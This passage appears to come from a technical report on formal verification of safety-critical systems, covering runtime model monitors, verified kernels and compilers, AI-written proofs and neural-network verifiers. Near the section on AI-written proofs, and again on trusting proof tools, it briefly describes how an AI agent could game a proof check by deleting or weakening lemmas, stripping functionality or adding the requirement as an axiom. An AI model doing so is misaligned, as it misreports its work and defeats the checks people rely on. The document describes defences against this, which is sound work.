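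In the earlier example of the following-distance rule, two cars travel at 20 metres per second and the rear car can brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder. The rule requires a gap of about 40.4 metres. Now suppose that worn tyres or a wet road reduce the rear car's braking to 3. The term for its braking distance changes from 21²/8 to 21²/6, and the required gap rises by nearly half:

```
d = 10 + 0.25 + 73.5 − 25 = 58.75 metres
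```

The old proof is still valid, and a proof checker would accept its certificate again. It establishes that 40.4 metres is enough if the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared. But if the front car now brakes as hard as the rule allows, and the rear car accelerates for the half-second the rule permits, the rear car hits it at 10.5 metres per second, or about 23 miles per hour.

Only one input is wrong, and the software is unchanged. If the software had accounted for the weaker brakes, the car could have kept the same gap safely by following at about 16 metres per second instead of 20.

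The car could always assume weak brakes, but it would then leave long gaps on dry roads, and other drivers would pull into them. Koopman and colleagues consider dividing the operational design domain into small parts, such as dry level roads and wet slopes, each with its own values. The car can then keep a shorter gap where the road is good. Some uncertainty remains, because the car may be using the values for one part while driving in another.

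### Checking whether the model still fits

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses the verified model to derive a test of whether the machine is behaving as the model allows.

An alarm that sounds when the robot touches the wall comes too late, so ModelPlex compares each set of measurements with the previous set and checks whether the model allows the change. If the robot in the wall example keeps a speed of 2 metres per second for 0.1 seconds, the distance has to shrink by 0.2 metres. If it shrinks by 0.3 metres, the model doesn't match what is happening. The robot may be going downhill, or the obstacle may be moving towards it, as a reversing van would.

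An engineer could write this test by hand for such a simple model but might easily forget a condition for a larger one, so ModelPlex uses the theorem prover to derive it. The prover starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones. It then transforms this statement, one proved step at a time, into an arithmetic test that an onboard computer can evaluate quickly. If the test succeeds, such a run exists and the original safety proof covers what the machine has just done.

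The method can produce three monitors. A model monitor makes the comparison just described. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors, so the planner that produced the command needs no proof. A prediction monitor tests whether a command would still be safe if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount before the next check. If any test fails, the machine switches to its fallback.

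Mitsch and Platzer tested a controller monitor and a model monitor together on a simulated water tank that must not overflow. After 4 seconds, the program commanded too much inflow, and the controller monitor rejected the command before it took effect. Between 12 and 14 seconds, slightly more water flowed in than the program had commanded. The controller monitor couldn't detect this because the command itself was fine. The model monitor detected it at the next measurement, while there was still time to drain the tank.

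A controller monitor can be small, but a monitor for a complete model can be much larger. The controller monitor for a ground robot contained 108 arithmetic and logical operations, and KeYmaera X derived it in about 23 seconds. For a system that adapts a car's speed to changing limits, an older version of the tool needed hundreds of manual steps to produce a model monitor with 19,850 operations.

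ModelPlex's runtime checks can miss a false assumption until the machine depends on it. For example, a car with weak brakes behaves exactly as the model predicts while it is cruising, so it passes every check. The mismatch appears only when the car brakes, and by then it may be 40 metres behind a car that is stopping hard. If the fallback is to brake, switching to it doesn't help much because it relies on the same weak brakes.

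Inaccurate sensors delay detection further. Suppose wet leaves reduce the delivery robot's braking from 2 to 1.6 metres per second squared, and each speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.05 metres per second. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the robot is only 0.04 metres per second faster than it should be, which is less than the possible error. The monitor is guaranteed to detect the difference only after more than half a second, when the robot has already covered at least 0.8 metres of the 1.25 it needs to stop.

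*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to inaccurate sensors and to disturbances such as wheel slip. The monitor infers what it can't measure from how other quantities change over time. The guarantees hold only if the errors stay within limits stated in advance. Without a limit on how far reality can depart from the model, ModelPlex still detects departures at each measurement, but it can't rule out unsafe events between measurements. It also can't react to a pedestrian whom the sensors never report.

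KeYmaera X remains part of the trusted base. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a separate, verified checker for the proofs that KeYmaera X exports.

### Testing models and simulators against real data

Engineers have to measure the brakes beforehand, because a monitor may notice too late that they are weak. The same need for measurement applies to a driving simulator, which is also a model, usually a more detailed one that nobody can prove much about.

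To validate the vehicle part of a simulator, engineers perform a manoeuvre on a test track and record the commands and the motion. They then give the simulator the same commands and compare the simulated motion with the recorded motion. They should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept, and test the simulator on recordings they didn't use to adjust it. A simulator tuned to reproduce 20 stops on dry asphalt will match those recordings even if it predicts stops on wet cobbles badly.

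The permitted difference between the model and the test measurements depends on how the safety argument uses the result. Suppose the robot's model predicts a braking distance of 1 metre and tests on wet leaves give 1.25 metres. This 25-centimetre error increases the required gap to pedestrians from 3.55 to about 4.2 metres, because the robot also takes longer to stop and the pedestrian keeps walking during that time. The developer can use the lower deceleration in the model or keep the robot indoors when there are wet leaves on the pavement.

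Measurements can refute a worst-case assumption but cannot prove it. If a model assumes that pedestrians walk no faster than 1.5 metres per second, a single pedestrian walking at 2 metres per second shows that the assumption is wrong. If a robot brakes hard enough in all of 300 stops, chosen at random from the conditions it will meet, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it would fall short in fewer than 1 stop in 100. To be equally confident of a rate below 1 in a million, they would need about 3 million stops without a failure.

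Models of other people's behaviour are harder to validate than models of brakes. Engineers can record traffic and compare how often real and simulated drivers brake hard or cut in, but the recordings may not contain rare combinations of events. When a simulator replays a recording, the recorded drivers can't react to what the simulated car does. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the original car did, the simulator may show a collision that a real driver behind it would have avoided. Simulated camera images need a separate comparison with real ones, since a perception system may recognise a simulated pedestrian and miss a real one in the same position.

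Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which researchers formalised 20 requirements for a spacecraft arm that has to grasp a piece of debris, including where the gripper makes contact and how much force it applies. They tested the system in simulation and then on a physical testbed. The physical tests showed that some requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation did not match what the hardware could do.

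## Proving the software and the platform beneath it

The proof about the robot and the wall assumes that a computer runs a very short program ten times a second. On a real robot, that program is compiled, runs under an operating system, and shares a processor with the route planner. A fault in any of these layers can make the assumption false even if the control code is correct.

### From the control code to the clock

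An engineer can prove that a robot's control function sends a brake command whenever the distance to a person is too small, for every combination of inputs. If the proof covers only this function, another part of the program can still write past the end of an array and change the stored distance. The function would still behave as proved, but it would use the wrong distance and may not send the brake command when a person is too close.

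Most compilers rewrite code to make it faster as well as translating it. A faulty rewrite might delete the test for a short gap, wrongly treating it as one that can never succeed. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines this danger in virtual machines that issue cryptographic proof that they have run a given program correctly. If the compiler has changed the program's meaning, the proof is genuine but applies to the wrong program. The researchers started from known bugs in LLVM, the framework on which the Rust compiler relies, and gave an AI agent up to four hours per bug to find a valid Rust program that ran incorrectly because of it. To confirm that the bug was the cause, the agent compared two compilers that differed only in the fix for that bug.

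The operating system's kernel keeps each program's memory separate and controls which program can use the processor. If the kernel has a bug, a fault in the route planner or an attacker who gets in through the camera software can overwrite the speed limit.

A proof about machine instructions applies only if the processor executes them as its manual describes. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions, and the recall cost the company $475 million. Radiation can also flip a single bit in a correctly designed chip. No proof about the software can prevent such faults, so aircraft makers run the same calculation on several processors and compare the results.

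Timing needs separate evidence, because most proofs about code establish what it computes, not how long it takes. The robot's 3.55-metre gap allows 0.3 seconds for the response. If the brake command takes 0.5 seconds, the robot travels 0.4 metres farther and the pedestrian 0.3 metres farther, so the robot needs a gap of 4.25 metres. On the Mars Pathfinder lander in 1997, a low-priority task held a lock that a high-priority task needed, while medium-priority tasks kept the processor busy. The high-priority task missed its deadline, and the computer repeatedly reset itself. To guard against delays, engineers first calculate the worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long a piece of code can take on a particular processor if nothing interrupts it. They then add the longest time it may spend interrupted or waiting for other tasks, which gives the worst-case response time.

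### What the landmark proofs cost

| Project | Code | Proof | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Metro line 14 | 86,000 lines of Ada | 27,800 lemmas | About 7 person-months on the lemmas that tools couldn't prove |
| seL4 kernel | 8,700 lines of C | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years |
| CompCert compiler | 6,000 lines | 32,000 lines, plus 4,000 that define the languages | About 3 person-years |
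| HACMS drone autopilot | 50,000 lines of C, generated from 10,000 | None for the whole program; the language rules out memory errors | Under 2 engineer-years |

Paris Métro Line 14 opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Its developers wrote the safety software with the B method, in which engineers refine an abstract specification in steps until a tool can translate it into ordinary code. Each step produces lemmas, small statements that together show that the more detailed version still meets the previous specification. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, reported in *Formal Methods: Theory Becoming Practice* (2007) that tools proved about 92 per cent of the lemmas automatically. Proving the rest took seven months. Writing the 115,000 lines of B took much longer, but the developers could leave out unit tests. For the layers beneath the software, they relied on a coded processor rather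 than the proof. It attaches a check value to each piece of data so that the system can detect a miscalculation and stop the train.

The proof of seL4 shows that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The proof has about 23 lines for every line of C (Donaldson, 2026). Donaldson also cites a study which suggests that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement. When the seL4 team added a new way for programs to reply to messages, repairing the proof took about a person-year. The original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed most of the dependence on the compiler by checking the kernel's machine code against the C. Blackham and colleagues had already calculated a limit on how long the kernel could delay an interrupt.

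CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. Its main theorem is that the machine code behaves as the source program does, provided the source program never does anything the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. A developer who wants a proof about a C program to hold for the machine code therefore has to prove first that the program has no such errors.

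HACMS, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012, tested whether proof could keep attackers out of vehicles. It used two aircraft, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which is a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start, a hired attack team could take over both. Engineers then rewrote the quadcopter's autopilot in a language that rules out memory errors, work that Hickey, Pike and colleagues describe in *Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs* (2014). On the helicopter's mission computer, engineers ran the software in separate compartments on top of the seL4 kernel. The attack team then had six weeks, the source code and full control of the compartment containing the camera software. They could crash that compartment but couldn't get out of it.

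*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes a February 2017 flight in which the camera software and a virus on a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked the helicopter. Some subsystems failed, but the aircraft kept flying safely, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

Most of the helicopter's software remained unproved. The proof covered the isolation between software components. The delivery robot needs the same isolation when its developer replaces only the route planner. But a kernel enforces whatever permissions engineers give it. If someone lets the camera software send messages to the flight controls, seL4 will deliver them, and its proof will still hold. The attack tests are ordinary test evidence, since they show only that one skilled team's attacks failed over six weeks.

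### Choosing a method

No program should divide by zero, overflow a number or read outside an array, so a static analyser can check for these errors without a specification. In 2003, Astrée, an analyser that uses abstract interpretation, proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, contained no such errors. According to its developers, the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Tuning an analyser until it stops raising false alarms takes longer. Even then, the analysis doesn't show whether the aircraft or robot brakes at the right moment.

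For properties of a particular program, developers can write annotations in the code and let an SMT solver do most of the proving. SPARK does this for a subset of the language Ada, and Verus does it for Rust. In SPARK, the declaration of a speed limiter might look like this:

```
function Limit (V : Float) return Float
  with Pre  => V >= 0.0,
       Post => Limit'Result in 0.0 .. 2.0;
```

The postcondition, `Post`, states what must be true of the result. Every caller must guarantee the precondition, `Pre`, and the tool reports an error at any call where it can't prove that the precondition holds. Requests for −50 and for the special value "not a number", which both got through the earlier two-line limiter, fail the precondition. If the number comes from an unverified planner, the developer has to test it before the call.

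Solvers can be unpredictable, however. Donaldson reports that renaming a variable or reordering two statements can make a proof fail even though the meaning hasn't changed. Amazon Web Services found that production code in Dafny, a similar language, sometimes stopped verifying after small edits elsewhere, and one of its teams had to delay releases. If the robot's proof fails this way, the checker rejects a safe update. That is a nuisance when the update is a new route planner and more serious when it is an urgent repair.

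A theorem prover is the most expensive choice and suits arguments that a solver can't find alone. CompCert's theorem covers every program the compiler might be given, and seL4's covers every sequence of requests to the kernel. Few companies could pay for such a proof themselves, but many products can use a finished kernel or compiler. A robot maker might run a static analyser over the planner, annotate the few hundred lines that limit speed and trigger the brakes, and install a kernel that someone else has verified.

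### Proofs written by AI agents

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026), Kan, Kan and Ertel gave whole lemmas to Claude Code, a general programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.7. Their main test was Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs that share memory, where a single lemma can take an expert days to prove. They deleted the proofs but kept the statements, cut the agent off from the internet, and allowed it 30 retries per lemma. After each failure, the agent received the error and the goal that was still open.

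The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the library's core, 79 per cent of them at the first attempt. The hardest took 28 retries. The run took about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma on average, on a flat-rate subscription that made it much cheaper than metered use. Earlier learning-based systems had proved between 12 and 48 per cent of easier collections. The agent completed all 318 proofs in one of these collections, where earlier systems had completed barely one in eight. An open-source model, Kimi K2.6, also proved all the lemmas in a sample of 40 short ones, but it took about seven times as long and often failed when a proof needed more than about 50 lines.

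The model's training data may have included the original Iris proofs, which are public. Kan and colleagues respond that, apart from trivial cases, the agent's proofs differ from the originals. They also had it prove 72 lemmas in another proof assistant, Lean, where nobody had proved them before, although most had counterparts in Rocq. A greater limitation is that experts had already divided the work into thousands of true statements, each provable with modest effort from the previous ones. The way they divide it affects the success rate. For the same material, the agent proved 75.5 per cent of the Rocq lemmas at the first attempt, compared with 90.3 per cent of the smaller Lean lemmas.

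In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The theorem covers the compiled binary running on a detailed model of an eight-core RISC-V computer, so the proof does not depend on the compiler being correct. It implies, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, even if the power fails at any moment.

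The proof has about 1.6 million lines, 240 for every line of the kernel's source. It took 102 days, including the time to build the framework, so the two researchers spent less than a person-year on it, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. They still did much of the design themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

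The theorem limits what the system may output but doesn't require any output, so a kernel that never ran a robot's braking routine would still satisfy it. The theorem also assumes that cores see each other's memory writes in order, but the RISC-V standard permits chips that reorder them.

Other projects have applied the method to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Verify, a project with the company Theorem. The specifications come from fuzz harnesses, small programs that developers already use to feed random data into a library to check for crashes. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the system turns each harness into the statement that the compiled program never crashes on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. A Claude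 agent proves the statement in Rocq, typically in about 600,000 lines. If it finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the new version, which it has done hundreds of times. An agent could also prevent crashes by removing functionality, so the developers penalise and audit patches.

A proof of this kind covers only the way the harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that returns stored data in pieces. Its harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, and this provably never crashes. But a program that stores 64 bytes and reads 40 bytes at a time gets 16 bytes from beyond the end on the second read. If the robot loads its map in pieces, the library's certificate doesn't cover the robot. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that include every permitted sequence of calls. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges, because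 the resulting statements are much harder to prove.

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. It gives the proof's length as over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library.

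These costs make it more realistic to require a new proof for every update. Rocq checks the 600,000 lines, so people only have to read the statement being proved. An agent that can edit files freely may pass the check by deleting or weakening a difficult lemma. Kan and colleagues therefore compare the finished file with the original list of lemmas. They also block commands that mark a lemma as proved without a proof. The robot's checker is also protected against such changes because it derives the statement from the submitted code.

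### Reasoning without a proof checker

A language model can also write an argument in ordinary prose that a program is correct. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) structures such arguments like a formal proof. For each function, a model describes in English what must be true before the function runs and what should be true afterwards. It bases this description on how other functions use the result, so that it doesn't describe a bug as intended behaviour. A model then works through the code block by block. If its conclusion doesn't match the description, it writes a test for the suspected bug, and reports the bug only if the test triggers it within ten attempts.

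Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system checked four AI-written programs, including a compiler and an operating system, totaling 277,000 lines. It found 522 new bugs in about two days, using 3.4 billion tokens. It found 339 bugs in the compiler, while a simpler version that directly asked the model whether each function was correct found 57.

FM-Agent provides a test that anyone can run for each bug it reports. When it reports no bugs, the function may be correct or the model may have made a mistake. In a preliminary experiment, Claude Code correctly predicted the results of small functions in 438 of 444 cases, or 98.6 per cent. If every step of an argument were that reliable and the errors were independent, a 50-step argument would be free of mistakes only about half the time. Ding and colleagues accept that their method can't guarantee correctness and don't offer it as a replacement for formal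 verification. A robot maker could use it to find bugs before paying for a proof, but it produces no certificate for a checker to examine, so a checker shouldn't accept an update on this basis.

When an AI model translates a program into a formal language and proves something about the translation, it is easy to miss that the translation may be wrong even if the proof is rigorous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a widely used database. Claude essentially reproduced the model from a well-known academic paper. That model passed every formal check but had little to do with etcd. Formal models written by leading AI models scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but only about 46 per cent on agreement with the real code.

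### Tying a model to running code

The academic paper in that case described Raft, a protocol that lets several servers keep identical copies of a log even when some fail. Researchers proved the protocol correct years ago, but programmers who implement it change details for speed or add features. The testing company Antithesis reports finding bugs in every major implementation it tested (*Verifying formal models of Raft implementations*, 2026). In November 2026 it set out to verify the designs actually used in two of those implementations, from etcd and HashiCorp.

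Claude Fable 5.2 read the code and wrote a model of each design in TLA+, a language for describing a system's states and the steps between them. People chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties. One of these is that the servers never elect two leaders for the same term, the period a leader serves.

The team used trace validation to check whether the model matched the code. The tester runs the real program, records events such as messages and votes, and checks whether the model allows that sequence. Suppose a server votes for A and then for B in the same term. If the model has no step for a second vote, the check fails, and either the program has a bug or the model is missing something the program is meant to do. Antithesis deliberately caused failures during its runs because servers that never crash or lose messages would exercise only a small part of the code.

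The team alternated between testing, model checking and attempted proofs, repairing the code or the model each time, until it had a complete proof and every test run agreed with the model. The proof covers all possible runs of the model, but trace validation covers only recorded runs, so the real program could still depart from the model in a situation that never came up. This guarantee is weaker than the xv6 result, which applies directly to the binary. But OSS-Verify and AlphaProof Code handle only programs that do one thing at a time, and Antithesis doesn't think it is yet possible to verify production distributed systems at the level of machine instructions.

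A robot maker could use the same method to compare recorded trips with the model of its control software. ModelPlex makes a similar comparison while the machine runs, so it also covers situations that testing missed, but only as they happen.

### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, read and tested three systems that other researchers had verified: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In one case, a server that crashed while replacing its saved state could lose data, a failure the proof did not cover because it assumed that saving worked.

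Robot software has similar connecting code. For example, an unverified driver might pass on the distance to a pedestrian in feet to control code that uses metres. A person 2 metres away would then register as more than 6 metres away, and the robot wouldn't brake. Because the bugs were concentrated in so little code, Fonseca and colleagues could build a tool to test that code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

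The results for CompCert are similar. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers and compared the compiled programs' behaviour. They reported more than 325 bugs in all. CompCert's wrong results came from its front end, which nobody had verified at the time. It also produced PowerPC instructions with numbers too large for the space available, because its model of the chip didn't include that limit, but the assembler rejected them. The testers found no wrong results in CompCert's verified optimisation steps after about six years of processor time, while every other compiler had bugs in its optimisation steps.

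More recently, a programmer tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with random data and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified support code that every compiled Lean program needs (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

These studies support proof where it has been applied, but a reviewer needs to know exactly what it does not cover, so that testers can concentrate on the drivers, the support code and the hardware model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug even in the official hardware model for RISC-V.

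### Trusting the proof tools

A bug in a proof checker could let someone prove a false statement. Sozeau and colleagues, in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), estimated that people had found about one such bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq. Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to depend on one by accident, but an automated proposer that submits thousands of certificates is more likely to find one, or to find a gap in the specification.

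A second, independently written checker makes it less likely that a false proof will be accepted, because the proof would have to get past both. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their whole xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean. Translation has its own risks, though, and they found a bug in the tool that converts the RISC-V model into Lean.

A certificate can also rest on axioms, statements that the checker accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation audited Lean proofs about SP1, a virtual machine that issues cryptographic proof of what it has run. The developers had openly assumed, among other things, that memory behaves consistently and that certain lookup tables are correct. Rocq and Lean can both list the axioms behind a theorem, so the robot's checker should compare that list with one that people have approved and reject the certificate if it uses any others. Otherwise a proposer could add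 the safety requirement itself as an axiom.

Aviation addresses doubts about tools by qualifying them under the DO-330 standard. The work required depends on what a faulty tool could do. A compiler or code generator can introduce errors into the aircraft's software, so if nobody checks its output for a Level A program, it needs the strictest of five qualification levels, whose requirements are nearly as demanding as those for the flight software itself. A proof tool can only miss existing errors, so it usually needs the lowest level, or the next one up if the developer also uses its results to justify skipping other work on the most critical software.

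At these lower levels, the developer writes down what the tool must do in this project, tests that it does so, records its known faults and freezes the version. A new version may need to be retested. Proof certificates reduce the work because the developer has to qualify only the small program that checks them, not the language model that searches for proofs.

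## Verifying components learned from data

A robot with a verified kernel and a speed limiter proved correct will still depend on neural networks whose behaviour nobody specified. Training sets a network's parameters, often millions of them, and a reviewer learns little from reading them. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. But a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so tools can prove statements about it.

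### Bounds and branches

Verifying a neural network usually means proving that its output satisfies a condition for every input in some region. Suppose a small network chooses a delivery robot's speed from the gap to the nearest pedestrian and the slope of the pavement. The property to prove might be that the speed stays below half a metre per second for all gaps up to 1 metre and all slopes up to 10 per cent. This region contains too many inputs to test one by one.

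A network small enough to check by hand shows how the tools work:

```
y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)      x1 and x2 between 0 and 1
```

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each ReLU here is one neuron. An engineer wants to prove that y is never more than 1.

Bound propagation computes ranges through the network layer by layer, as abstract interpretation does with programs. The differences x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron returns a value between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because tracking ranges alone ignores the fact that the two neurons share their inputs. For y to reach 2, x1 would have to be both larger and smaller than x2.

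Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and calculates the bounds again for each one:

- If x1 is at least as large as x2, the left neuron returns x1 − x2, which is at most 1, and the right neuron returns 0. So y is at most 1.
- If x2 is larger, the left neuron returns 0 and the right neuron returns x2 − x1, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1.

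In a larger network, each neuron that needs a split can double the number of cases. 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, and no known method avoids this growth for every network. Many neurons, however, keep the same sign throughout the region and need no split. A tool can also split the inputs. In the smaller network, halving both input ranges gives four squares, and interval bounds prove that y is at most 1 on each. Splitting inputs works for a network with a handful of them, but even a small colour photograph has thousands.

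Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The engineer can replace both neurons with their lines:

```
y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1
```

The inputs cancel out, and the proof needs no cases. The verifier α,β-CROWN propagates lines like these on a graphics processor, adjusts them to tighten the result, and splits neurons where the bounds are still too weak. It won the latest annual contest for such tools, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

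If the engineer makes a false claim, for instance that y never exceeds 0.9, the tool should return a counterexample such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Several tools look for a counterexample first and attempt a proof only if they don't find one. A tool that runs out of time returns "unknown".

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu is the member of the ACAS X family designed for drones. Its table of scores took up too much memory, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 neurons, takes in five numbers that describe the encounter, and scores five possible turning advisories. The system follows the advisory with the lowest score.

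In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to test Reluplex, an SMT solver that they had extended to handle ReLUs. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when necessary. They wrote ten properties, one of which requires that the network not report that the way is clear when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

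In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Engineers can now run the same checks in commercial software, as in MathWorks' worked example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

These networks suit proof because every input is a physical quantity, so people can say which encounters a region of inputs contains and which advice would be wrong there. But each property concerns a single piece of advice, whereas Jeannin and colleagues' proof for the original ACAS X also covered how the aircraft moves afterwards. To get a comparable result for a network, a verifier has to analyse it together with a model of the aircraft's motion.

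One set of problems in the competition does this for a small drone that can move in two dimensions. The aim is to prove that the controller is stable, meaning that the drone settles back to its target state from anywhere in a given region. The problems use a second small network to approximate the drone's motion, so that the tools can handle the motion and the controller in the same way. Two tools solved all 80 problems. The network has only 275 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the result applies to a real drone only to the extent that the approximation matches its motion.

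### Results of the 2026 competition

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The main track had 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results differ greatly from set to set:

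| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

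The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of the properties to be proved about it let only a single pixel vary. The road-sign networks are much smaller, yet no tool proved anything about them. In 36 of the 45 problems, α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered picture of a road sign that the network classified differently. The best of these networks had classified 96 per cent of ordinary German test images correctly, so its test score did not reveal this weakness.

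Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no penalties for wrong answers. The AI agent Claude Code wrote it over two months for Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. Writing a competitive verifier used to take a research group years, so developers may soon be able to check a result with several independent tools, which would be useful because many of the tools make mistakes.

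Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the main track. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. α,β-CROWN had one, in a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate how often a tool declared a false property proved. Agate's developer attributes many of its penalties to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

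The competition results may also miss some false proofs. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, and the organisers can reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but it had ten penalties elsewhere, and the set's creators had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, so the results don't show whether all of ACT's proofs are correct. Another entrant, SobolBox, estimates the network's output range from samples and reports a property as proved if that range contains no violation, a method its developer acknowledges is unsound.

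For a sign-off, the lack of proof certificates is more serious than any single error. Verifiers in the competition must give a counterexample when a property is false, but only a verdict when it is true. Without a certificate, the delivery robot's proof checker would have nothing to check, and the whole verifier, including its code for the graphics processor, would become part of the trusted base. Researchers have begun to generate certificates for networks, and the organisers hope to require them eventually.

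### Robustness is not correctness

This kind of proof is hard to apply to a camera network because nobody can define the region. VGGNet16 takes 150,528 numbers as input, and nobody can write down which arrays of that size show a pedestrian. If somebody could, the robot could use that definition instead of the network.

Researchers usually prove that a network is robust. They take a human-labelled photograph and prove that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount. This property is precise, but it doesn't guarantee that the network recognises pedestrians, because a network that labels every image "empty pavement" is also robust.

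A robustness proof also covers only small changes to the pixels of existing photographs. When a pedestrian in a dark coat takes a step, pixels along the edge of the coat change from dark to light, a far larger change than the proof covers. One set of properties in the competition, from indoor robotics, defines the permitted changes as camera movements instead. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties and refuted 6. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a delivery robot moving at 2 metres per second covers in five millionths of a second.

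Training can make a network easier to verify, but doing so lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks for this purpose. The four in the table below sort small photographs into ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN could prove that no permitted change to the image alters the answer.

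| Permitted change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 levels | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 2 of 255 levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| 8 of 255 levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 of 255 levels | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% |

Allowing larger changes lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. If a robot maker accepted such a loss, its robots would miss more pedestrians in normal conditions in return for a guarantee about small disturbances that may rarely occur. The wide network in the second row is more accurate than the standard one but harder to verify, and the tool ran out of time on 14 per cent of its images.

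Some researchers avoid describing pixels by adding a second network that generates images. In one set of problems, the generator draws a scene from the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The network under test then estimates the distance from the image. A verifier analyses both networks together and tries to prove that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. Such a proof would establish correctness, which a robustness proof can't do. Out of 21 such properties, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and refuted 12.

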